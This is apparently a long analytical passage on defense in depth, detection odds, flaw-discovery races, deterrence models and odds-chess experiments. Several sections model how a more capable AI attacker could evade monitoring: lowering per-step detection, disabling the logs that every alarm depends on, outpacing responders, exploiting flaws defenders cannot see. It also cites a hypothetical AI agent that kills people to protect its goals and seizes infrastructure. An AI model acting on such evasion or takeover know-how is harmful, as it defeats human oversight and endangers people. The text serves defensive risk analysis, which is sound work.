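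Designers can diversify layers in three ways, from least to most ambitious. Separation only isolates the layers, for example with different power supplies or different teams. Forced diversity requires different methods, such as two algorithms for the same task. Tailored diversity makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others, as in the bottom row of the table. Tailored layers can do better than layers that fail independently, but the designers need to know where each layer is weak.

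Building defenses separately often makes their failures less independent than hoped. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expects this problem to be worse when one family of AI models writes, defends and tests software. A model that tends to write a certain flaw will probably also tend to overlook it. Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found many shared failures, as well as research suggesting that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve.

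Ghanem proposes measuring how often the reviewing model misses flaws made by the model that wrote the code, and dividing that by how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and anything higher means the two models share blind spots. Buying the second model from another company only partly helps, because companies train their models on much of the same public material. Conventional analysis tools and formal verification don't share these blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover, but they can't check whether the specification itself is right. Ghanem presents the claim that all three roles fail together as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured it directly.

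If the evidence holds up, defenders who use copies of one AI model in every layer may get little more protection than a single layer would provide. An attacker with access to the same model could practice on it privately until finding an attack that every copy would miss.

The same arithmetic applies to the techniques that developers use to make AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They compare seven techniques and tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses overlap. It can therefore be better to add an unreliable technique with different weaknesses than a reliable one with the same weaknesses. For example, if the existing technique fails 10%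 of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time reduces that chance to 3%.

### The intruder's dilemma

Attackers who need to stay hidden also have to succeed every time. The security specialist Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, points out that defenders need to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders notice each step 20% of the time, it stays unnoticed with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Bejtlich adds that larger incidents are more likely to attract attention. At the same detection rate per step, an attack of 50 steps would stay unnoticed about once in 70,000 attempts, which would make it very hard to take over a society in secret if doing so required that many steps.

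This helps only if defenders detect the attack early enough. Suppose the tenth step does the harm, and the attacker completes four steps in the time defenders take to respond. Defenders must then detect one of the first six steps, and the attack gets through 26% of the time. If the attacker completes nine steps in that time, defenders must detect the very first step, and the attack gets through 80% of the time. So an AI attacker that is no stealthier than a human one can still gain a great deal from speed.

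Someone must also be able to respond to alarms. A monitor that checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand produces 1,000 false alarms a day, and tired staff may dismiss a real one. Even a correct alarm is useless if nobody has the authority to shut the system down. Bejtlich notes that security teams often cannot see enough of the network to detect intruders, because other people own the computers.

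A capable attacker can lower its risk of detection in several ways. If it cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 2% per step, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps unnoticed. If it needs only three steps, it has about a 50% chance of staying unnoticed even at the original 20%. It may also cause a common-cause failure in the monitoring, for example by switching off the records that all the alarms depend on. A 10% chance of doing so would raise its chance of staying unnoticed over the original ten steps from 11% to about 20%.

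TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on the same blog, argues that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and forever. It says short stays and small thefts are harder to detect, but still good for the defense because they limit what an intruder can achieve. This is reasonable for data theft, but less reassuring if one brief action, such as releasing a pathogen, can do lasting harm.

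Detection also limits how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure leads defenders to end the campaign with probability d, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)].

With p at 1% and d at 20%, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 5%, however long it is prepared to continue. If d were zero, it would be certain to succeed eventually. A 5% chance would deter an attacker that acts only when its chance is above 21%, but not an agent that expects to be shut down anyway and will act on any chance above 1%.

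### An arms race over many surfaces

So far each side's abilities have been fixed. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which attacker and defender both invest in AI. The attacker's investment, a, has two effects. It makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does, and it makes the defender's existing AI less effective, because the attacker designs its methods around the defenses it meets. For a single attack surface, the probability of a breach is

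q = q0·h / [q0·h + (1 − q0)(1 + δ·d·s)].

Here q0 is the probability of a breach before either side invests, and h is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1 and rises with a. The defender's investment is d, and its effectiveness, δ, falls as a rises. The defender can process an amount s of useful monitoring information.

Suppose q0 is 50%. If the defender invests until δ·d·s reaches 2, the probability of a breach falls to 25%. The attacker then invests enough to double h, which raises the probability to 40%. If the same investment also halves δ, the probability returns to its original 50%, though both sides have spent money. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems first and fix the flaws they find, but Bono expects this only to reduce the effect. A defender has to make repairs safely and keep its systems running, while an attacker can adapt at once.

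Bono then compares how much one more unit of investment achieves for each side. The ratio R divides the attacker's effect on the probability of a breach by the defender's effect, so a value below 1 favors the defender. With N similar attack surfaces and no investment yet on either side, the ratio is

R0 = α·N^ρ / [δ0·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))].

- α is how quickly the first investment in AI strengthens the attack.
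- N is the number of attack surfaces.
- ρ is how thinly the defender's monitoring capacity spreads over them, from 0 (every surface gets the full capacity) to 1 (they divide a fixed capacity equally).
- δ0 is the effectiveness of the defender's AI before the attacker adapts to it.
- s is the defender's total monitoring capacity, as above.
- γ is how much a signal on one surface helps to detect attacks on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a signal on that surface itself).

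The next table sets α to 1, δ0·s to 2 and ρ to 1.

| Number of surfaces (N) | R0 at γ = 0 | R0 at γ = 0.1 | R0 at γ = 0.5 | R0 at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

A defender that watches 100 surfaces separately is at a large disadvantage. Sharing even a little information helps a lot. At γ = 0.1, the ratio never exceeds 5, however many surfaces there are. The choice of ρ matters just as much. If automated monitoring covers every new surface as well as the old ones, ρ is 0 and R0 is at most 0.5 even without sharing.

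R0 leaves out the erosion of defenses, because at the start there are none to erode. Once the defender has invested, erosion adds a term to the ratio that grows in proportion to d, so a defender that begins with an advantage can lose it. Breaches can also be common when R0 is low. Bono describes full sharing as neutralizing the attacker's advantage from having many surfaces to choose from, but this refers to the value of each side's next investment, and the chance of a breach somewhere still rises with N. If 100 surfaces each have an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one is 63%.

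Sharing also doesn't make up for a much stronger attacker. If α rises from 1 to 10, R0 at full sharing rises from 0.5 to 5. To restore the balance, the defender would need better AI or far more monitoring capacity. Bono doesn't estimate any of these quantities from real organizations. He also treats γ as given and costless, and assumes that all surfaces are alike.

Bono's analysis of deterrence is the part of his work most relevant to an AI attacker with a great deal to gain. A complex attack over many surfaces leaves related traces, and a defender who can connect those traces may make the attack unprofitable. Ordinary criminals may then give up, but an attacker with a very large payoff, such as a government pursuing a high-value target, switches to simpler attacks on single surfaces. Bono still counts this as a benefit because those attacks are less powerful. They may still succeed, though,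 if the attacker is far more capable than the defender.

Economic incentives also discourage companies from sharing information about attacks, because other companies receive most of the benefit. When a company strengthens its own defenses, it partly diverts attackers to other companies. Bono therefore expects companies to spend too much on private defense and too little on sharing, although he argues this informally rather than deriving it from the model.

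### Three barriers to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea of layers to humanity as a whole. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or permanently preventing recovery. The probability that a given threat causes extinction is

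p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If these are 10%, 50% and 20%, the probability of extinction is 1%.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given budget could halve each one. A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. For instance, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so money does more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies for afterwards. Where all three barriers have a fair chance of working, a large enough budget should support all of them, because each becomes harder to improve as spending on it grows.

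Because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the multiplication is valid even if the barriers share weaknesses. But defenders then have to estimate these chances for threats that have already beaten the earlier barriers. If they assumed a 10% chance of failure for each barrier, based on experience with ordinary disasters, they would put the risk at 1 in 1,000. An AI that has defeated serious efforts at prevention is probably far more capable than an ordinary threat, and might have an 80% chance of beating each of the other two barriers. If the chance of beating prevention stayed at 10%, the risk would be 6.4%.

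Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include an example of this kind, in which unexpectedly rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Its power grows in a few large steps, which gives defenders few opportunities to respond, although blocking even one step would help a great deal. At the last barrier, the agent, unlike a virus or an asteroid, can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. Isolated, self-sufficient refuges with permanent crews might still protect some people, although the agent would be looking for them.

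The model leaves out interactions between the barriers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the spread of disease but also delay research on a treatment. An intelligent attacker could exploit such conflicts by provoking a response that weakens resilience.

The model also covers only extinction, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that humanity could lose its future in other ways. An AI that wants control of factories, power stations and computers doesn't have to find every refuge. Survivors in hiding would deter it only if they had a realistic chance of retaking control, so defense against such an attacker depends mostly on prevention and response.

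## Models of the race to find and repair weak points

Defenders can also remove weak points instead of guarding them. If both sides search the same system, the outcome depends on who finds each flaw first and how quickly defenders repair the ones they find. Cheap AI would let both sides search much harder, and several researchers have modeled which side would gain.

### More searching helps attackers first

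Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment by the same proportion. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth favors the attacker at first and the defender later. By analogy, a wall along half a border does little because the attacker can go around it, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first.

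In the software version, a system has N flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability q. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and they missed. If the two searches are independent, the average number of these is

N × q × (1 − q).

With 1,000 flaws, the number known only to the attacker peaks at 250 when q is 50% and falls to about 10 when q is either 1% or 99%. At 1%, the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds because the two sides rarely find the same ones, while at 99%, defenders have repaired almost all of them.

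Defenders can be far along the favorable part of the curve and still not deter anyone, because a single flaw may be enough for an attacker. An attacker that holds 10 flaws on average almost certainly has at least one. To bring its chance of holding any flaw below 21%, the average has to fall to about 0.24, which requires q to exceed 99.97%.

The forum post *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* argues that conditions in software security have always been unfavorable to defenders. Skilled people are scarce, so attackers and defenders have each examined only a small share of the world's code, with little overlap. The post predicts that AI will move both sides toward examining all of it and eventually leave attackers with nothing to exploit, after a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027.

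This assumes that defenders do search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that many companies spend little on security because attackers have never found them worth the trouble. Such companies never reach the later part of the curve, where investment favors defense. If the attacker finds half of the 1,000 flaws and the defender only 1%, the attacker is left with 495 that the defender has not repaired.

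A growing system also favors attackers. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, say that the attacker's advantage will tend to grow exponentially if the surface at risk does. They offer no model for this, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's equations give a milder result. Suppose each side has enough capacity to find 500 flaws. The attacker finds 250 that the defender misses if the system has 1,000 flaws, 375 if it has 2,000 and 475 if it has 10,000. This number can never exceed the 500 that the attacker can find. The attacker's advantage grows without limit only if its capacity also grows and the defender's doesn't keep up.

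### Flaws only the attacker can see

So far both sides have had the same ability and differed only in luck. Now suppose the system has 20 further flaws that the attacker can recognize and the defender can't, however long it looks. Such a flaw might depend on an interaction among five programs that no human or defensive tool can follow. If the attacker finds all 20, its holdings change as follows.

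| Chance that each side finds an ordinary flaw | Ordinary flaws the attacker alone holds | Total with the 20 hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 250 | 270 |
| 99% | 10 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 21 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

The hidden flaws hardly matter when there is little searching, because the attacker has plenty of ordinary ones, but they matter most once defenders have fixed the ordinary ones. More investment in the same kind of search cannot bring the total below 20, so the reassuring half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if there are no hidden flaws, or almost none. For a defender facing a more capable adversary, the number of hidden flaws is the most important unknown in the model.

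Correlation between the two searches can help or hurt the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it helps when the sides are otherwise equal, because the defender then tends to repair the same flaws the attacker finds. In the extreme case, each side finds every flaw up to some level of difficulty and none above it. If both sides are at the same level, they find the same flaws, and the attacker has none left to exploit. But if the attacker's level is even slightly higher, it also finds every flaw between the two levels, and the defender can't find those by repeating its search.

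An attacker can deliberately search where defenders don't. Developers often test programs by feeding them large amounts of random or malformed input, a technique called fuzzing. *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* notes that attackers concentrate on code they know nobody has fuzzed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) notes more generally that defenders may spend more on finding bugs and still repair none of the ones the attacker holds.

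According to a guess in the forum post, Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. If that code had 1,000 severe flaws, 200 to 300 would remain for a better searcher to find. The author has no direct way to measure this share, and assumes that most severe flaws are easy to spot once someone reads the right piece of code. Exceptions include race conditions, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The author is least sure how many more of the cryptographic weaknesses a better searcher could find.

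If defenders later acquire the attacker's search ability, they can find the same 20 flaws, but by then the attacker may have found new ones. Suppose the defender is always one generation of AI behind and each generation reveals half as many new flaws as the last. The number of flaws known only to the attacker then falls from 20 to 10 to 5, and after seven halvings it averages less than 0.24. If each generation instead reveals 20 new flaws, the number stays at 20.

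Defenders can also make hidden flaws less useful without finding them, by making an attack pass through several programs. Real attacks often need several flaws; the Stuxnet worm, for example, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. If 20 of a company's 100 programs each contain one hidden flaw, and an attack has to pass through four programs chosen at random, the chance that all four are flawed is only about 0.1%. This helps less if the attacker has many routes to choose from. With 1,000 such independent routes, the chance that at least one is open is about 71%.

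### Closing every hole

A defender with enough time might remove all the flaws it is able to find. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this would happen. They are concerned with attacks on AI systems, such as a document with hidden instructions that hijack an AI assistant, but the mathematics applies to any list of flaws. It requires three things:

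- Discovery is persistent. In every round of testing, each flaw still open has at least some fixed chance, ε, of being found.
- Repair is effective. Defenders close each flaw they find before the next round.
- There are no regressions. Later changes never reopen a closed flaw.

If the number of flaws, N, is fixed and defenders have at least an ε chance of finding each remaining flaw in every round, they will eventually close all of them with probability 1. Each flaw takes at most 1/ε rounds to find on average, so closing all N takes at most N/ε rounds on average, or 100,000 rounds for 1,000 flaws and an ε of 1%. Defenders will usually finish much sooner because they search for all the flaws at once. The chance that any flaw remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which in this example falls below 1% after about 1,150 rounds.

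The first condition fails for a flaw that only the attacker can find. For that flaw, ε is zero and the expected wait is infinite. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a defender will close the flaws it can find.

The other two conditions are also hard to meet. A filter that blocks one malicious prompt may let a paraphrase through, and further training can undo an AI model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers save every past attack and test each update against all of them. They also suggest testing each update on harmless requests that the system must still accept, since otherwise it could pass by blocking everything.

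Repairs that close whole families of flaws save much time. Suppose each round of testing turns up one of 1,000 flaws at random, including ones already closed. If each repair closes only the flaw that turned up, defenders need about 7,485 rounds on average to close them all, because most late rounds turn up flaws they have already fixed. If the flaws fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, they need about 29. A family-wide repair can even close a flaw the defenders could not have found, if it shares a cause with one they did find. Such repairs are probably a weaker defender's best way to deal with hidden flaws.

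Most systems keep growing. Each new feature adds code, and AI models that can read longer documents are open to attacks that were previously too long to fit. Majumdar and Chavan prove that defenders of a growing system still fix each particular flaw eventually, if they have a lasting chance of finding it. But they may never have fixed every flaw at once. Majumdar and Chavan relate this to an earlier proof by Apostol Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible attack. Regular updates can eventually block any given attack, but they always leave some other attack open.

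Suppose a developer introduces one serious flaw a month and takes ten months to fix each. It will then have ten open flaws on average, indefinitely, even though it fixes every one. If new flaws arrive at random, the developer would have to fix each within about a week to have a 79% chance that none is open at a given moment. Even that may not deter a patient attacker, which can keep looking until a flaw appears.

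### Repairs that fall behind

A defender who finds flaws faster doesn't always repair them faster. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organizations that keep acquiring new flaws and have limited staff to check, patch and test. An organization that can repair 100 flaws a month keeps up when its tools report 80, but if better tools report 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month and overworked staff get worse at judging which reports are urgent. Publishing a repair also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

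*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines such a repair queue with a crowd of attackers. In its main model, each attacker working on an open flaw attracts others until it exploits the flaw and leaves. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if defenders both discover flaws and clear the repair queue faster than the crowd grows. Speeding up the faster of the two does little good.

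In their example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and they clear the queue at a rate of 0.20. Attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before it is repaired. AI then doubles the rates at which attackers join and defenders discover and patch flaws. Patching now keeps up easily, but the crowd grows at 0.55 while discovery reaches only 0.50, so the average number of exploits becomes infinite. This happens because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract so many attackers, not because attackers exploit every flaw without end.

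*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* seems to contradict *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), in which a fourfold speed-up on both sides leaves the usual number of open flaws unchanged. The models differ in what AI speeds up. The older model accelerates everything, including the arrival of new flaws, so the same events happen in a quarter of the time. Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which flaws arrive and the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If those rates doubled as well, the average in their example would stay at 34. An equal boost to both sides is therefore neutral only if it applies to every step, and some steps, such as shutting down a power plant to install an update, won't speed up just because software does.

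Modeling attackers as a growing crowd works well for criminals who hear that a flaw is easy to use. It works less well for a single AI attacker, although copies of one system could share a discovery in the same way. If one exploit would be enough to cause lasting harm, the defender needs to know the chance of a first exploit, and the average number of exploits per flaw is little help in estimating that chance.

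### The price of deterrence

An attacker may decline to search even when it might find something. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender first commits to a level of protection and the attacker, having seen it, chooses how much effort to spend. Both sides race to find one flaw. The outcome depends on five quantities besides the attacker's effort, a:

- m is the rate at which defenders find and remove the flaw before anyone uses it.
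- μ is the rate at which they repair the damage after a break-in, so a break-in lasts 1/μ on average.
- v is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside the system.
- r is the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort.
- c_A is the attacker's cost per unit of effort.

The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m), so its expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a.

When a is very small, the first term is close to vra/(mμ). The first bit of effort therefore earns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c_A per unit. Further effort earns less and less, because the attacker is increasingly racing against itself. If the first bit doesn't pay, no amount will, and the attacker does best by not searching at all when

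mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

If the defender falls short of this, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

| θ | Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0% |

To offset a hundredfold rise in θ, the defender thus has to make both discovery and repair ten times as fast, or one of them a hundred times as fast. This is fairly good news for defenders, because an attacker that searches ten times as productively raises θ tenfold, and the defender can offset that by making each about 3.2 times as fast.

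But θ has no upper limit. If the prize is enormous or search takes almost no effort, no real defender can achieve the rates needed for deterrence, and at the rates it can achieve, the chance of a break-in approaches 100%. The defender can try to make search harder again, for instance by limiting the attacker's computing power or number of attempts. It can also try to penalize failed searches, since in this game the attacker loses only its effort when a search fails.

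The favorable square root also depends on the prize building up over time, as it does for a spy who reads a company's email. If the attacker instead gains a fixed prize, V, as soon as it gets in, by copying itself elsewhere or releasing a pathogen, later repair doesn't reduce its gain. The same calculation then gives the condition m ≥ Vr/c_A, which doesn't include the repair rate μ, so a prize a hundred times as large requires the defender to find flaws a hundred times as fast. If only the attacker can see the flaw, m is zero and no speed of repair is enough.

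Deterrence may cost more than it saves, even when it is achievable. Suppose θ is 100, both rates start at 5, and each additional unit of either costs $1 million. Raising both to 10 achieves deterrence and costs $10 million. If a break-in costs the defender $50 million per unit of time, the expected loss at the starting rates is $5 million (a 50% chance of a break-in that lasts a fifth of a unit), half the cost of deterrence. Buying somewhat faster repair and accepting the remaining risk costs slightly less than leaving the rates unchanged. In this example, full deterrence becomes the cheapest policy only when a break-in costs at least $200 million per unit of time. These numbers are illustrative, as are Majumdar and Chavan's, so we can't use the model to judge whether deterrence is worth its cost for real organizations.

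Partial defenses can also provoke an attacker to try harder. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) find that a defender whose system starts out very vulnerable may be unable to deter attacks fully at a reasonable cost. A smaller investment may then reduce vulnerability only to the middle range, where the attacker gains most from spending more. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker may also respond to faster discovery with more effort, although its chance of success never rises as a result.

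The organization that has to pay for deterrence usually bears only part of the loss if deterrence fails, even when the loss of human control is at stake. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for what a data breach costs their customers. A company that ignores those costs will rationally choose far too little protection for everyone else.

### Cheap intelligence for both sides

The AI entrepreneur Richard Socher argues in *AI Safety Paradox* that superintelligence will help defenders more than attackers. He assumes that a system has a large but finite number of attack routes and that covering one costs c, so a defender with a budget of B can cover B/c of them. As intelligence gets cheaper, c falls until the defender can afford to cover them all. With a million routes and a $100 million budget, the defender covers 1% of them at $10,000 each and all of them at $100 each. Attacks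 may remain cheaper than defenses, but Socher thinks this stops mattering once both cost almost nothing.

This agrees with the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, and the deterrence game partly supports it. One unit of discovery rate costs the attacker c_A/r. If repair speed is fixed, Majumdar and Chavan's result implies that full deterrence is worth buying when the defender's price for the same unit is at most L/(2v) times the attacker's, where L is the defender's loss per unit of time. If AI cuts both prices by the same factor, this condition doesn't change. Nearly free search therefore doesn't give the attacker a decisive advantage if the defender's search is also nearly free and can find the same flaws.

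Socher also assumes that defenders usually have more money than attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives some support for this in cybersecurity. Nearly everyone has systems to protect and comparatively few people attack them, so defenders form a large market for new security tools. Defenders can also quickly share what they learn from an attack on any one of them. But their total spending is divided unevenly among companies, and an attacker can target the ones that spend least.

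The weakest part of the argument is c, which combines the cost of devising a defense with the cost of putting it in place. Suppose $1,000 of the original $10,000 pays for physical work, such as replacing a controller in a water plant. Even if devising defenses becomes free, the defender can cover only 100,000 of the million routes, or 10%. Socher suggests that an AI could prepare countermeasures against every possible pathogen in advance. He puts the number of viable viruses at about 40,000, but this figure comes from an AI tool's analysis, which is too weak a basis to rely on. Even if it is right, an attacker needs to make only one virus, while the defender would have to run trials for 40,000 vaccines, build factories to make them and find people willing to take them.

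Even when the number of attack routes is finite, it can be far too large for a defender to cover them one by one. A protein of 100 amino acids, for example, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Most are harmless or useless, but a defender can ignore those only if it can tell which ones are dangerous at least as well as the attacker can.

Socher acknowledges that his argument fails if the number of routes is infinite, or if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders can't. A more capable adversary is close to the second case, since it would cheaply find some attacks that the defender couldn't find however much it spent. He answers the more alarming scenarios by arguing that anyone with a nearly magical AI could use it to make a nearly magical vaccine. That is true if the best AI works for the defenders, but in the case at issue it doesn't.

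### Where defense may never saturate

Socher's argument also requires that covering every route is physically possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this condition saturation and list three others that together guarantee an eventual advantage for the defender. First, full coverage of a route must stop attacks along it. Second, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps while coverage is incomplete, which explains the attacker's early advantage. Third, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails along every route.

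They doubt that missile defense can reach saturation. In a standard model, the defender divides its D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose an unintercepted missile has a 50% chance of hitting, and an interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile. If the defender fires one interceptor per missile, 10 missiles score 2.5 hits on average and 1,000 score 250, so the attacker gains from any proportional increase on both sides. To keep the chance of any hit below 21%, the defender needs five interceptors per missile against 10 missiles (50 in total) and 12 per missile against 1,000 (12,000 in total). An attack 100 times larger therefore requires a defense 240 times larger. A ship could in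 theory saturate its defenses with a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way long before they formed one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

Biology may be another domain without saturation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, having the better AI would not be enough for a defender. This claim is tentative and concerns cures, not measures such as air filters. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work.

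They also leave deception to future work. Protection against deception is harder to maintain than a software repair, which can stay in place for years. Employees forget their training or leave, and a trick that fails on one person may work on the next. According to a UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 19% of British businesses had given any staff cybersecurity training in the previous year. Companies could train far more people, but they would have to keep doing it, and they might never finish if the attacker keeps inventing new lies. Requiring two people and a physical key for a dangerous action avoids much of the problem, because fewer lies could then cause harm.

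Attackers can run into limits too. The paper on compute efficiency notes that at some point a better model stops being more useful for a given task, which lets developers with fewer resources catch up. Once an attacker has found every flaw in a program, greater intelligence won't reveal another. Defenders a few years behind could then find the same flaws, and the outcome would depend on whether full knowledge favors repair or attack. It should favor repair in well-maintained software, but knowing exactly how an incurable pathogen works might not save anyone who is already infected.

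## Experiments with unequal opponents in games and simulated networks

The models of layers and searches do not give values for their most important quantities, such as how large a gap in ability a defender can offset and how many flaws only the attacker can see. Contests between unequal opponents can measure these quantities on a small scale. Their organizers can vary the players' ability and the starting position separately, which is rarely possible in a real conflict.

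### Chess with a missing piece

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program roughly as strong as Stockfish, has versions built for this, and by December 2025 they had played over a million online games. In the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a point. International Masters are typically rated around 2,400 and grandmasters 2,500 or more. The best human is rated about 2,830 and Leela above 3,600, but programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs, so the two scales are only roughly comparable.

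In November 2025, the chess engine Leela played 31 games against 17 players, starting each game without one of its rooks. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. Leela also played blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

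A knight is a smaller handicap, and few people can now win fast games with it. The American grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that he won none of the ten games at the fastest setting. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook but still lost 9.5–4.5. Humans do better with more time. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2,473, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move and beat Leela 4.5–3.5. According to VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by steering into closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a type of position that chess programs have long played badly.

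Leela can even start without its queen against an opponent who is missing only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which titled players tried to beat it over a series of blitz games. They played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, won his series, 20–14, and the runner-up lost 32–25.

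The table collects the estimates of how strong a human has to be to score 50%.

| Leela's handicap | Blitz | Classical (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Above Nakamura's level | About 2,600 |
| Rook | About 2,900 | About 2,400 |
| Two knights | No estimate | About 2,000 |
| Queen for a knight | About 2,600 | No estimate |
| Queen | Close to International Master level | No estimate |

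These are informed guesses from small samples, mostly from people who work on the program. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games by handicap and rating, also notes that its samples are often too small for confident conclusions and that its figures probably favor Leela.

A modest head start can offset a very large gap in skill. Without a handicap, a chess player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about 0.3%. If the stronger player starts a classical game without a knight, that rises to roughly 50%. So the stronger player does not win from every position, and people can measure how large a head start the weaker player needs. Time matters about as much as material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the difference between blitz and classical play at rook odds is about 600 rating points, although only the humans used the extra time. An attacker that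 also used the extra time would gain something from a slower contest.

Chess scores understate how well the weaker side does at pure defense, because a defender doesn't need to win. Leela won only one of its eight games against Benjamin, or 12.5%. That record would deter an attacker that acts only when its chance of success is above 21%, but Leela's 58% win rate in rook-odds games in Jerusalem would not. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually accepts a repetition of moves when it is far behind. A more determined attacker would refuse, and Leela itself once passed up a draw against Benjamin, playing a weaker move to keep its chances of winning.

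A defender's own mistakes can also erase a head start. In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook won only when a computer check rated their moves at least 97% accurate, and some lost with 90–92%. Leela keeps the position complicated and gradually reduces its disadvantage until one serious mistake by the human makes the game close. It then usually wins because the human makes more small errors. People who run a water plant or a hospital network also make both serious and small mistakes.

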